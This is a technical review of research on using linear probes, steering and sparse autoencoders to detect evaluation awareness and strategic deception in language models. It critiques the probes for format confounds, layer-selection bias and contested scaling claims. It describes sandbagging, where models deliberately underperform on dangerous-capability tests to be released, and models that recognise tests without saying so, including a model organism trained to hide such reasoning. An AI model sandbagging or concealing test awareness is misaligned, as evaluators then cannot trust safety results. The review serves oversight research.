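# Linear representations of evaluation awareness and strategic deception in language models

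## What are linear probes and steering, and what would they have to show?

Evaluation awareness is a language model's ability to tell a test from real use. Strategic deception is misleading someone to achieve a goal, which excludes errors, fiction and role-play. Either can make a model's answers in safety tests a poor guide to what it will do after release. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of both in the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. Their main tools are linear probes, which turn those numbers into a score, and steering, in which researchers change the numbers while the model runs and check whether its output changes too.

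*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear case of evaluation awareness in Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. During an information-retrieval task, the model wrote, unprompted, that one statement did not belong with the rest and was probably there as a test. Evaluation awareness is "verbalised" when it appears in the model's output, as it did here, and "unverbalised" when only the model's internals suggest it.

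As an example of strategic deception, suppose a developer tests whether a model knows how to culture a dangerous pathogen, and the model deliberately gives wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly so that the developer will release it. Researchers call this sandbagging. Nguyen and colleagues cite experiments by van der Weij and others in which frontier models, when instructed to or after extra training, hid dangerous capabilities while keeping their scores on harmless tasks.

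A model's answer to "Does this look like a test?" does not settle whether it was already aware of being evaluated. Testers ask this question and ordinary users seldom do, so, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, asking it may cause the awareness it is meant to measure. A model that deceives strategically may also answer falsely. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model's output mentioned being evaluated too often for the tests to be reliable. The evaluator could see the problem in that output, but unverbalised awareness would not appear there, which is the argument for examining the model's internals.

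### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the architecture behind current chatbots, each token has a vector (a list of typically several thousand numbers) that passes from layer to layer. This vector is the residual stream. A layer never overwrites it, only adds to it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in their survey of the field:

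new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's vector on its own. The vector at a given layer and token is called an activation, written *a* below. No operation in the residual stream singles out individual components of this vector, so a concept may lie along any direction, and a researcher who inspects the components one at a time could miss it.

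The simplest way to find a candidate direction begins with contrastive pairs, prompts that are meant to differ only in the property under study. Heidari and colleagues use 16 pairs, in which one prompt announces a conversation with a real user and the other a conversation with an AI evaluator. The difference-in-means direction is then

v = (mean on evaluation prompts − mean on deployment prompts), scaled to unit length

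and the score of any new activation is the dot product a·v: multiply matching components and add up the results. Heidari and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so in their paper a high score means that a prompt resembles real use.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose two evaluation prompts have activations (3,1) and (5,3), and two deployment prompts have activations (1,1) and (1,3). The evaluation mean is (4,2) and the deployment mean is (1,2). Their difference is (3,0), which scaled to unit length gives v = (1,0). The means score 4 and 1 along v, so the threshold halfway between them is 2.5.

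| Prompt | Activation a | Score a·v | Class at threshold 2.5 | After removal of v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | (3,1) | 3 | evaluation | (0,1) |
| Evaluation | (5,3) | 5 | evaluation | (0,3) |
| Deployment | (1,1) | 1 | deployment | (0,1) |
| Deployment | (1,3) | 1 | deployment | (0,3) |
| New prompt | (2,5) | 2 | deployment | (0,5) |

The new prompt counts as deployment, but with a threshold of 1.9 it would have counted as evaluation. Because the classification depends on the threshold, most papers report the AUROC, which doesn't need one. It is the probability that a random positive example (here, an evaluation prompt) scores above a random negative one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. The evaluation prompt scores higher in all four evaluation–deployment pairs in the table, so the AUROC is 1. Adding a third deployment prompt with a score of 4 would put one of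 six pairs in the wrong order and lower the AUROC to 0.83. A probe can have a high AUROC and still use a bad threshold. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, choose their threshold on one dataset and use it on others, where the scores may all be higher or lower.

Logistic regression is the other common way to build a linear probe. It estimates the probability that a prompt belongs to the evaluation class as 1/(1 + e^−(w·a + b)), adjusting the weights *w* and the constant *b* to fit the labelled examples as well as possible. The difference-in-means direction depends only on the two class averages, whereas logistic regression can use any combination of components that separates the classes. With thousands of components and a few hundred prompts, such a combination nearly always exists, so only the score on prompts not used for fitting counts as evidence. Even then, the probe may be detecting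 something else that all the evaluation prompts share, such as a multiple-choice format.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation as a sum f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each dᵢ is a learned direction and each fᵢ is a strength of zero or more. Its training penalises both the rebuilding error and the number of strengths above zero, so that only a few directions are active at once. Each direction is called an SAE feature, and researchers name it afterwards, usually from the texts on which it is active. The rebuilding is imperfect. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026), an SAE with 16,384 features for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct produced vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.89 to the originals, where 1 would mean the same direction. A search through an SAE's features cannot find information that is lost in the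 rebuilding.

### Changing the activation

Steering replaces *a* with *a* + αv while the model runs. In the example, steering the deployment activation (1,1) with α = 2 gives (3,1), the activation of an evaluation prompt. If later layers use the first component, the model should now behave as it does in a test. The same α can mean different strengths in different papers. Heidari and colleagues multiply the direction by the average length of an activation, so α = 1 is a large intervention that adds a vector as long as a typical activation. At some strengths and layers, one of their models, Qwen3-32B, returned empty responses. A change in output alone therefore proves little, and experimenters need a random-direction control, which repeats the intervention with random vectors of the same size.

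Removal replaces *a* with a − (a·v)v, which sets the score to zero. In the last column of the table, the evaluation activation (3,1) and the deployment activation (1,1) both become (0,1), so they have the same effect on later computation. But deployment prompts originally scored 1, so removal doesn't turn the evaluation activation into the original deployment activation. It may instead produce an activation that ordinary text never produces.

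### When a concept is a direction

Linear probes and steering both assume that models represent high-level concepts as directions in some representation space. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) gave this informal idea two formal versions, built on counterfactual pairs such as "king" and "queen", and proved that one connects to linear probing and the other to steering. The two versions coincide under a suitable way of measuring angles, and the same word pairs can then be used to construct both a probe and a steering vector.

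*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proofs behind this often-cited result apply only to the final layer, just before the model converts its activation into probabilities for the next token. Experiments mostly find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and nobody has explained why. The evidence for using a probe on a middle layer is therefore entirely experimental.

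Lee and colleagues also separate a strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses lies along a direction, from a weak one, that some features do. No counterexample can refute the weak version, because a defender can always reply that the feature tested is not one of those that do. They propose that a claim should name its model, layer, feature and dataset. One of their examples shows why the choice of feature matters. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a small model that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Probes that distinguished black pieces from white reached 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while probes that distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's reached 99 percent. The information about the board was the same, but the model had organised it around whose turn it was. The distinction between "evaluation" and "deployment"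 is also a human one, and a model may divide situations differently.

The strong version now has well-documented exceptions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the days of the week, and the months of the year, on a circle in calendar order. A circle needs two dimensions, but so does a pair of unrelated directions, so they tested whether the features were reducible. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into statistically independent parts (as with latitude and longitude) or into parts that are never active together (as with breeds of dog). The weekday circle does not come close to splitting in either way. Engels and colleagues then changed the position on the circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models answered questions such as which day comes two days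 after Monday. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation did.

Later work has qualified that picture. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved activations in equal steps around the weekday circle of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the model's output changed little near each day but sharply between days. Clock times shifted an activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and steering along the circle had almost no effect on the predicted hour. These results fit seven separate states better than a continuous scale. Similarly, if a probe for evaluation awareness gives a score halfway between "test" and "real use", the score need not represent partial suspicion of a test, and may not correspond to anything the model uses. The shape of a representation can also mislead researchers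 about how the model computes. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B adds months by ordinary base-10 addition and converts the sum back to the circle only in late layers. Barez and colleagues reasonably treat the linear hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings.

### Decoding, use and transfer

Results about evaluation awareness and deception can support three different claims: that a probe can decode the state from activations, that the model uses the state to produce its output, and that a few directions capture the state across settings. The two-dimensional example shows why these claims need separate evidence. Suppose the model's last step uses only the second component and gives a cautious answer whenever that component exceeds 2. The probe along (1,0) still separates tests from real use perfectly, but steering along (1,0) by any amount, or removing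 that direction, doesn't change the answer because the last step doesn't use the first component.

A different kind of test, such as a long task with software tools, might produce the activations (1,6) and (1,8). Both score 1 on the old probe, which classes them as deployment. The difference in means between these tests and the same deployment prompts points along (0,1). Each kind of test now has a direction that separates it perfectly from deployment, but neither direction detects the other kind. In two dimensions, using both directions solves this, but in a space with thousands of dimensions, every new kind of test could require another direction.

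Lee and colleagues formally distinguish between decoding a feature from a model and the model using it. A feature is linearly represented if some linear function of the activation predicts it with an error below a stated tolerance. The model uses that representation only if a specified change to it produces the matching change in output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example of the difference. Let a hidden label Z be 0 or 1, and let the model give option A the score 0 and option B the score Z − 2. Z can be decoded exactly from option B's score, which is either −2 or −1, but the model always picks option A because 0 is higher than both.

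Trained networks can also represent information without using it to answer correctly. GPT-2 has the weekday circle, but Engels and colleagues found that it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer with 73.9 percent accuracy on trials where the model had answered incorrectly. Models can also use information that probes mostly fail to recover. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that swapping certain middle-layer activations between images changed the answers of models that count objects, although probes recovered little about the count from those activations. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a state is absent or unused.

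In a setting closer to deception, Tiwari and colleagues used a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was under instructions to answer falsely. They ranked SAE features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each one. The top 100 features of the two rankings had 12 in common. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer on 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only on probe alignment flipped about 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. This is one probe on one model, and the probe's direction as a whole did affect behaviour. But the experiment undermines the assumption that the features most aligned with a probe are the ones that cause the model's answer.

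Evidence that a model uses decodable information has to come from interventions. Earlier work by Elazar and colleagues, summarised in *Before the Choice* (2026), removed information to test whether it was used or only decodable. Successful steering along *v* shows that the direction can influence the output, though perhaps only at strengths that never occur in normal operation. A change after removing the direction is better evidence that the model was relying on it, provided that removing random directions has less effect. If nothing changes, the model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere. Engels and colleagues guarded against such backups by replacing the rest of the activation with its average.

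Transfer is a demanding test of the claim about a few directions. Researchers fix a direction using one kind of prompt, then apply it unchanged to another kind, from a different source and in a different format. Successful steering is not enough, because many directions can have the same effect. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner, cited by Nguyen and colleagues, found more than 800 mutually orthogonal vectors that each steer a model towards writing code. Barez and colleagues likewise caution that a single direction can make a model refuse or comply without capturing everything about how the model represents refusal. Transfer matters most for goals that arise in training without anyone planting them, because researchers have no labelled examples of these goals from which to compute a direction and would have to use one computed in another setting.

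## Can a linear probe tell a test from real use?

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with nine frontier models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best AUROC in that study was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts, in which a model works through a task with software tools. Nguyen and colleagues report that the models' judgments correlated strongly with people's. The cues that revealed a test included evaluation jargon, tools for submitting an answer and unusually formal exchanges.

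Li and colleagues repeated the measurement on 12 models released between April 2025 and March 2026, using 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model acts as a judge and answers up to five closed questions about a transcript, such as whether its likely motivation was to accomplish a practical task or to measure performance. The score is a simple proportion:

P(eval) = answers that point to an evaluation / questions asked

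Li and colleagues choose the questions separately for each judge, because a set that works well for one can work poorly for another. With these questions, AUROC ranges from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the four open-weight models fall between 0.78 and 0.81. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each score higher than the same company's older models.

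The judges partly detect the style of the model that wrote the transcript. In one experiment, six models judged transcripts of real coding sessions that the same six models had generated. All six judges rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the least test-like. Which model wrote the transcript accounted for 11.25 percent of the variance in P(eval), though it should have accounted for none because every transcript came from real use. A judge's AUROC therefore depends on which models wrote the deployment transcripts, and Li and colleagues found that this can change how the judges rank.

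The line between a test and real use can also be unclear. One transcript contains a request for a spreadsheet that models profits, with a note that the final message will be graded. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro classified it as a test, treating the mention of grading as decisive. GPT-5.4 classified the task as practical, on the grounds that people review work in real workplaces too.

Asking the model also alerts it to the possibility of a test, which is one reason Li and colleagues report AUROC. If the question raises the scores of all transcripts equally, their order stays the same and so does the AUROC. But both can change if the question mainly raises suspicion about ambiguous real conversations. A model may also recognise more tests when asked than it mentions unprompted. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites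 results from the UK AI Security Institute on two successive Anthropic models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent of evaluations and Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent, but the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent. Opus 4.6 may have noticed tests without mentioning them, or may have recognised them only when asked.

### Probes on Llama 3.3 70B

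Nguyen and colleagues looked for a distinction between tests and real use in the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 80 layers. At every layer, they computed a difference-in-means direction from each of six sets of contrasts, which gave 480 probes. To score a prompt, they took the dot product of each token's activation with the probe's direction and averaged the results.

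They compared the probes on stages_oversight, a part of the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD) with 400 prompts labeled as testing or deployment. For each of the six sets of contrasts, they kept the layer with the highest AUROC on SAD. The table lists the four best probes and three baselines.

| Probe or baseline | Contrast behind the direction | Layer | AUROC on SAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD Correct Choice | right and wrong answers to "testing or deployment?" | 24 | 0.829 |
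| Simple Contrastive | opposite answers to "are you being evaluated?" | 23 | 0.816 |
| Truthful Statements | answers to true-or-false questions about facts | 23 | 0.795 |
| Theory of Mind vs ShareGPT | textbook reasoning questions and real user requests | 24 | 0.794 |
| Count of special characters | none | none | 0.598 |
| Prompt length | none | none | 0.584 |
| Random direction | none | 23 | 0.517 |

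The weakest of the six probes reached 0.642, at layer 71. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the model represents the difference between evaluation and deployment, most distinctly in its earlier layers. The baselines make it unlikely that the probe measures only length or punctuation.

These directions separate the two groups of SAD prompts, but the contrasts used to build them suggest that they may not represent being tested. In the Simple Contrastive pairs, both prompts ask the model whether it is aware of undergoing an evaluation, and only the answer differs. The direction therefore separates claiming to be under test from denying it, and may partly reflect the difference between "yes" and "no". For SAD Correct Choice, the right answer is "testing" for some prompts and "deployment" for others, so the direction should mostly reflect correctness. The Truthful Statements questions have nothing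 to do with tests, yet the probe built from them came within about 0.02 of Simple Contrastive, while the probe built from SAD's own contrast between testing and deployment is not in the top four.

Nguyen and colleagues picked each probe's layer by its AUROC on SAD and then reported that same AUROC, which also inflates the scores. With 200 prompts in each class, a score unrelated to the labels would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.03, and the best of 80 such independent scores would average about 0.57. This effect is too small to explain 0.816. But the random direction was tested only at the layer already chosen for the trained probe. SAD's two groups of prompts also differ in topic and style, so many directions will separate them to some degree, and the best random direction out of 80 layers might score much higher than 0.517. A fairer procedure would choose the layer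 on one half of SAD and measure the AUROC on the other half, for both trained and random directions.

The SAD-trained probes have a further advantage. Nguyen and colleagues built them from 280 of the 400 prompts in the same subset and list all 400 for validation. The 0.829 score may therefore be partly based on prompts that helped set the direction. Simple Contrastive used no SAD prompts for its direction, so its 0.816 is more informative. The classification threshold also came from SAD, which affects accuracy but not AUROC.

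Results on other datasets avoid most of these problems, because Nguyen and colleagues kept the direction, layer and threshold fixed. The evaluation prompts came from GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (hard questions from over a hundred subjects). The deployment prompts came from WildChat (real ChatGPT conversations) and Alpaca (short instructions). The Simple Contrastive probe transferred best, with high accuracy on several of these datasets. SAD Correct Choice was second, and the other probes were less consistent.

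This is better evidence than the SAD score, and it bears on transfer as well as decoding. However, each of these datasets belongs entirely to one class, so any feature that distinguishes GSM8K from WildChat would help the probe. The probe's mistakes are consistent with this problem. It misclassified some deployment prompts as tests when they resembled benchmark mathematics, such as a request to find the three least common values in a list. Prompts it classed as tests also tended to be slightly longer and more structured. To distinguish detection of tests from detection of their format, a study would need prompts that vary the two independently.

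### Does the score rise with model size?

If larger models distinguish tests more clearly, the problem will grow as developers build them. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), Chaudhary, Su and colleagues report that it follows a power law across 15 models. The smallest has 0.27 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts in training, and the largest has 70 billion. They used the Simple Contrastive pairs to build a direction at every layer of each model, tested it on SAD and kept the best layer. A power law in the number of parameters N would have the form

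|AUROC − 0.5| = c · N^β

where c and β are constants, so that doubling the size always multiplies the distance from chance by the same factor. The law cannot hold indefinitely, since the distance cannot exceed 0.5.

Scoring a probe by the absolute distance of its AUROC from 0.5 is generous, because a probe with an AUROC of 0.3 counts as much as one with 0.7, even though it ranks deployment prompts above tests, the reverse of what its direction was meant to do. Larger models also usually have more layers, which gives them more chances of a high score when only the best layer is counted. The main evidence is a smoothed trend line through one point per model, and the authors report no exponent.

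The selection of models matters more. Chaudhary and colleagues name only ten models outside the Qwen 2.5 family, and they left Qwen out of the main analysis. Qwen's scores did not rise with size, and its best layers were in different places. They attribute this to contamination, meaning the models may have seen evaluation data in training. Excluding a family that contradicts the trend makes the trend look more general than it is. The abstract of their online post describes a study of Qwen and LLaMA, so Qwen was probably one of the two families they originally studied. Among the models they kept, Gemma-3-27B departed from both its family's pattern and the general one.

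The chat template, the fixed text that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends, also affected the result. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, reached a much higher best score with its default template than with two alternatives. Differences between model families may therefore partly reflect their templates.

Manek (2026) brought Qwen back into the main analysis in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, with six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Manek used nearly the same method, with the same 203 contrastive pairs and 400 SAD prompts, and also asked each model to classify every prompt in one word. In the table, relative depth is the position of the best layer, from near 0 for the first layer to 1 for the last.

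| Model | Best AUROC | Relative depth | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.330 | 0.560 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.960 | 0.492 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.970 | 0.475 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.560 | 0.590 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.021 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.031 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.885 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.976 | 0.610 |
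| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.304 | 0.507 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.375 | 0.508 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.430 | 0.515 |

Qwen's AUROC rises, falls and partly recovers, while Gemma's falls steadily. An AUROC near 0.75 on 400 prompts has a standard error of about 0.024, so the gap between the two largest Qwen models could be sampling error. Qwen's drop from 0.792 to 0.690 and Gemma's from 0.756 to 0.586 are too large to explain that way. Gemma 2 27B is close to chance, since the highest AUROC among its 46 layers could average about 0.56 even if the probe's scores were unrelated to the labels.

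Both studies found that Qwen's scores do not rise steadily with size. Chaudhary and colleagues also tested Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, whereas Manek tested Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, so Manek's results show that the power law is not universal, but not that the original measurements were wrong. A comparison with Nguyen and colleagues also suggests that the law is not universal. With the same contrastive pairs, the probe on Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.873, higher than the 0.816 on a Llama model 70 times its size. The two Llama models also differ in training, but a law that holds across families should apply despite such differences.

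Manek's more novel claim is that, in both Qwen and Gemma, the best layer for probing is late in most of the smaller models but early in the largest. Manek suggests that larger models may encode the distinction between tests and real use more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt, but cautions that probes alone cannot confirm this.

For Qwen 2.5 14B, the best probe's AUROC of 0.754 may reflect only the vocabulary of SAD's two groups of prompts, not the model's understanding of its situation. The probe's relative depth is 0.021, which in a 48-layer model means the first layer. Manek records activations just before each layer's attention step, and before the first such step no token has received information from any other. Taken literally, this means the probe averages a score for each token in isolation and would give the same result if the tokens were shuffled. Manek computes the probe's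 direction at the answer token, which at that point carries only the identity of the letter A or B, so the direction could be only the difference between the two letters.

Choosing the best layer on the test set also makes the depth result fragile. If a model has one peak in an early layer and a nearly equal one in a late layer, a few prompts could determine which counts as the best. Manek had only three sizes of Gemma. Qwen's best layer moves to the start of the network between 7 and 14 billion parameters, but none of the six Qwen models falls within that range. The two Llama models peaked in the middle layers.

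### Memorised prompts and the model's own answers

Contamination could affect these results, whichever conclusion they support. A model that had memorised SAD might separate the prompts by recognising each one. Manek notes that the evidence of contamination in Qwen came from mathematics benchmarks, and ran two checks on SAD itself. In the first check, each model saw the opening 60 percent of each of 50 prompts and wrote a continuation. Manek compared the continuations with the real endings using ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, on a scale from 0 to 1. All 11 models scored between 0.114 and 0.158, and Qwen did not stand out.

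The other check used perplexity, which is lower for text that a model predicts better. Memorised prompts should therefore have lower perplexity than comparable new ones. Manek compared 100 prompts from stages_oversight with 100 from another part of SAD, and in every model the perplexity of the stages_oversight prompts was 1.18 to 6.31 times as high. The comparison is imperfect because the two parts share some question text. Both checks are evidence against word-for-word memorisation, which weakens the reason for excluding Qwen. Manek acknowledges that models may still have learned what tests look like from the many discussions of AI evaluation in their training data.

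The last column of the table compares the probes with the models' own answers. The probe on Qwen 2.5 3B has an AUROC of 0.792, or about 72 percent accuracy at the best threshold if both classes' scores are normally distributed with equal spread. When asked, the model was right 47.5 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Manek takes such gaps as evidence that models represent more than they express.

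Some of the gap may come from the measurement. A model that answers "evaluation" to everything gets 50 percent accuracy, even if it gives that word a higher probability on real tests than on real requests. A fairer comparison would rank the prompts by that probability and compute an AUROC for the model's own answers. The answers may also depend on how the question is worded, and Manek tried only one wording. For Llama 3.2 1B, the accuracy covers only the 60 percent of prompts on which it gave a usable answer.

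Gemma 2 2B shows the opposite gap, with 77 percent of the prompts answered correctly and a probe AUROC of 0.756, which corresponds to roughly 69 percent accuracy on the same assumption. The model evidently had information about the prompts that the probe did not recover, so the lower probe scores of the larger Gemma models would not be enough to show that those models were less aware. However, their answers were also less accurate.

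### Did the model recognise the test?

In most of these open-weight models, a direction computed from other prompts separates SAD's two classes better than chance. Heidari and colleagues found an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer in all six models they examined. But a probe with an AUROC of 0.8 misorders one in five pairs made up of one example from each class, which makes it too unreliable to classify a single conversation.

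SAD's labels also record where a prompt came from, which can differ from how the model interpreted it. A model might treat a benchmark question as an ordinary request, or a real user's puzzle as a test. To test whether probes detect when the model itself recognises an evaluation, Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism, a model trained to have a behaviour so that researchers can study it. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that write the section sign (§) in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model to keep using the sign but stop discussing evaluations in its reasoning. Researchers can then label each prompt by whether the model's response contains the sign.

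The label has some validity, since the sign tracks recognition of test-like questions, but it misses other forms of suspicion. When the system prompt said the conversation was not an evaluation, the model used the sign in fewer than 1 percent of its answers on every dataset reported. Without that statement, it tended to use the sign on prompts where the original Qwen had remarked that the question looked like a test (a rank correlation of 0.42), but not on prompts where the original had commented on an evaluator's intentions (−0.09).

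Donnelly and colleagues fitted ten probes to the original Qwen and applied them to the trained model before it produced the sign. At the best position in the text, the four directions from contrastive prompts had median AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56 across four datasets, which is about chance. The best probe, fitted to reasoning in which the original model mentioned being tested, reached a median of 0.661. One contrastive direction scored 0.931 on BBH, a reasoning benchmark, but every BBH prompt began with "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973.

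This is the most direct test of the probes described so far, and they mostly failed it. It involves only one trained model, and the extra training may have changed that model's activations enough to make probes from the original model less accurate. Still, the result shows that a probe can separate labelled datasets without reliably detecting whether a model has recognised a particular prompt as a test.

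These AUROCs do not measure whether the information affects a model's behavior. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, the probes' directions separated the SAD prompts, but steering with them barely reduced sandbagging. Donnelly and colleagues built a direction from 16 contrastive pairs. Its median AUROC was 0.485, about chance, yet adding it at six layers raised the share of answers containing the sign from 5.0 to 40.8 percent on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

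## Does the probe detect the test or the format of the prompt?

Benchmark prompts tend to pose a self-contained question, list lettered options and stop where the answer should go, while real users write loosely and ask for help with their own problems. A probe can therefore distinguish benchmark prompts from user prompts by format alone.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how serious this problem is on SAD's stages_oversight prompts, where the tests are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts are real user requests. A classifier given only which words each prompt contained reached an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out prompts. Words such as "choice" and "choices" indicated a test, and "write", "message" and "me" indicated real use. Length alone gave 0.595, so Nguyen and colleagues could not have detected the problem with their length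 baseline. A high AUROC on SAD can therefore come from wording alone, although the classifier's score is not directly comparable to that of a difference-in-means probe built on other prompts, because only the classifier was trained on SAD's own labels.

Noël also checked how well a meaningless direction would do. The check starts from Manek's contrastive pairs, with activations aᵢ and bᵢ, and flips the sign of each pair's difference at random before averaging:

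d = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), where each sᵢ is +1 or −1

Noël's scrambled directions keep the prompts, the activations and the choice of the best layer, but remove the consistent contrast that gave the original direction its meaning. Manek's probe on Qwen 2.5 7B had an AUROC of 0.690, which is 0.190 from chance. The scrambled directions averaged 0.220 from chance with one of Noël's two ways of presenting the prompts to the model, and 0.203 with the other. Across four Qwen models and both presentations, scrambled directions reached 70 to 116 percent of the published distance from chance.

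Better contrastive pairs do not solve this if the test set is confounded. Heidari and colleagues built their direction from closely matched pairs, but tested it on separating WildChat conversations from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and these datasets also differ in topic and style. Their random-direction control makes it unlikely that an arbitrary direction would do as well, but it cannot show which difference the probe detects.

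### Crossing format with context

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied the purpose of a prompt and its layout separately, using four sets of prompts.

| Format | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark template | Bench-Eval: questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | Bench-Deploy: ShareGPT requests rewritten as benchmark items |
| Free-form text | Casual-Eval: first turns of MuTual dialogues | Casual-Deploy: first messages from ShareGPT |

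MMLU and ARC are multiple-choice benchmarks, and ShareGPT is a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT. To make Bench-Deploy, the language model DeepSeek-V3 sorted ShareGPT requests by the kind of reasoning they needed and rewrote those that fitted a benchmark template, for example as questions with four options. Its instructions were to preserve the original task and not to mention evaluation.

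The benchmark prompts had a median length of 248 characters, and the ShareGPT messages 113. Devbunova divided the benchmark lengths into 30 bins and drew the same number of ShareGPT messages for each bin, ending with 1,076 prompts in each set. Some of the rewritten prompts contained an answer that DeepSeek-V3 had filled in, which made them look less like benchmark items. The standard probe classed 55 to 70 percent of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation before Devbunova removed these answers, and 94 to 95 percent afterwards.

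The probes were logistic regressions on the last token's activation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe was trained only on Bench-Eval and Casual-Deploy, which is the usual comparison in this field. The paired probe was trained on 80 percent of the prompts in all four sets and tested on the rest. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

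| Probe | Bench-Eval | Casual-Eval | Casual-Deploy | Bench-Deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| Paired | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The standard probe's classifications follow the prompt's format in every column. Results at the other reported layers, from 8 to 31, were nearly the same. The probe classified almost none of the ShareGPT requests as evaluation when DeepSeek-V3 rewrote them in academic prose without a benchmark template, so a formal tone does not explain the results.

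The 94.5 percent counts as an error rate only because Devbunova labels prompts by their origin. Once a real request is rewritten as a four-option question, little in the text suggests a real user, and a model that recognises tests could reasonably classify it as a test. The experiment therefore shows that we can't tell from the usual training data whether a probe detects evaluation or benchmark layout. It doesn't show that the probe's classifications differ from the model's.

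### Does the paired probe fix the problem?

Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the concept of evaluation because it classified only 7.2 percent of the rewritten requests as tests. But the text of those requests doesn't show who is asking, so the probe must be using some other difference between them and real benchmark questions. The topics differ, and DeepSeek-V3's phrasing may differ too. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found one such difference when they ran the same prompts through Gemma-3-1B-Instruct. One SAE feature had an average strength of 12.3 on Bench-Eval and at most 1.7 on every other set. The tokens most closely associated with it are words for "statement" or "assertion" in three languages, so it probably responds to a phrase common in benchmark questions.

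The perfect score on Casual-Eval is even less convincing. Its prompts come from *MuTual* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2020), a dataset built from English listening exams for Chinese high-school students. In the original task, a model reads a dialogue and chooses the one logical reply out of four. Devbunova kept only the first turn of each dialogue and describes the result as an approximation of a conversational test. One of these dialogues opens with a man telling a woman that she has forgotten her phone. Without the rest of the dialogue and the four replies, that line tests nothing, and a person or a model would have little reason to think it was a test.

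The paired probe could identify these lines in several ways. Cui and colleagues note that the grammar is much simpler than in other dialogue datasets, because the exams are for learners. The dialogues also mark each speaker with "M" or "F", an obvious cue if Devbunova's version kept the labels. The lines are short, about 20 words on average across the dataset, and Devbunova did not match their length to the other sets. The training and test prompts came from the same four sets, so the paired probe could reach its scores by learning to recognise each set. A random split could also put a ShareGPT request in the training data and its rewritten version, with the same label, in the test data.

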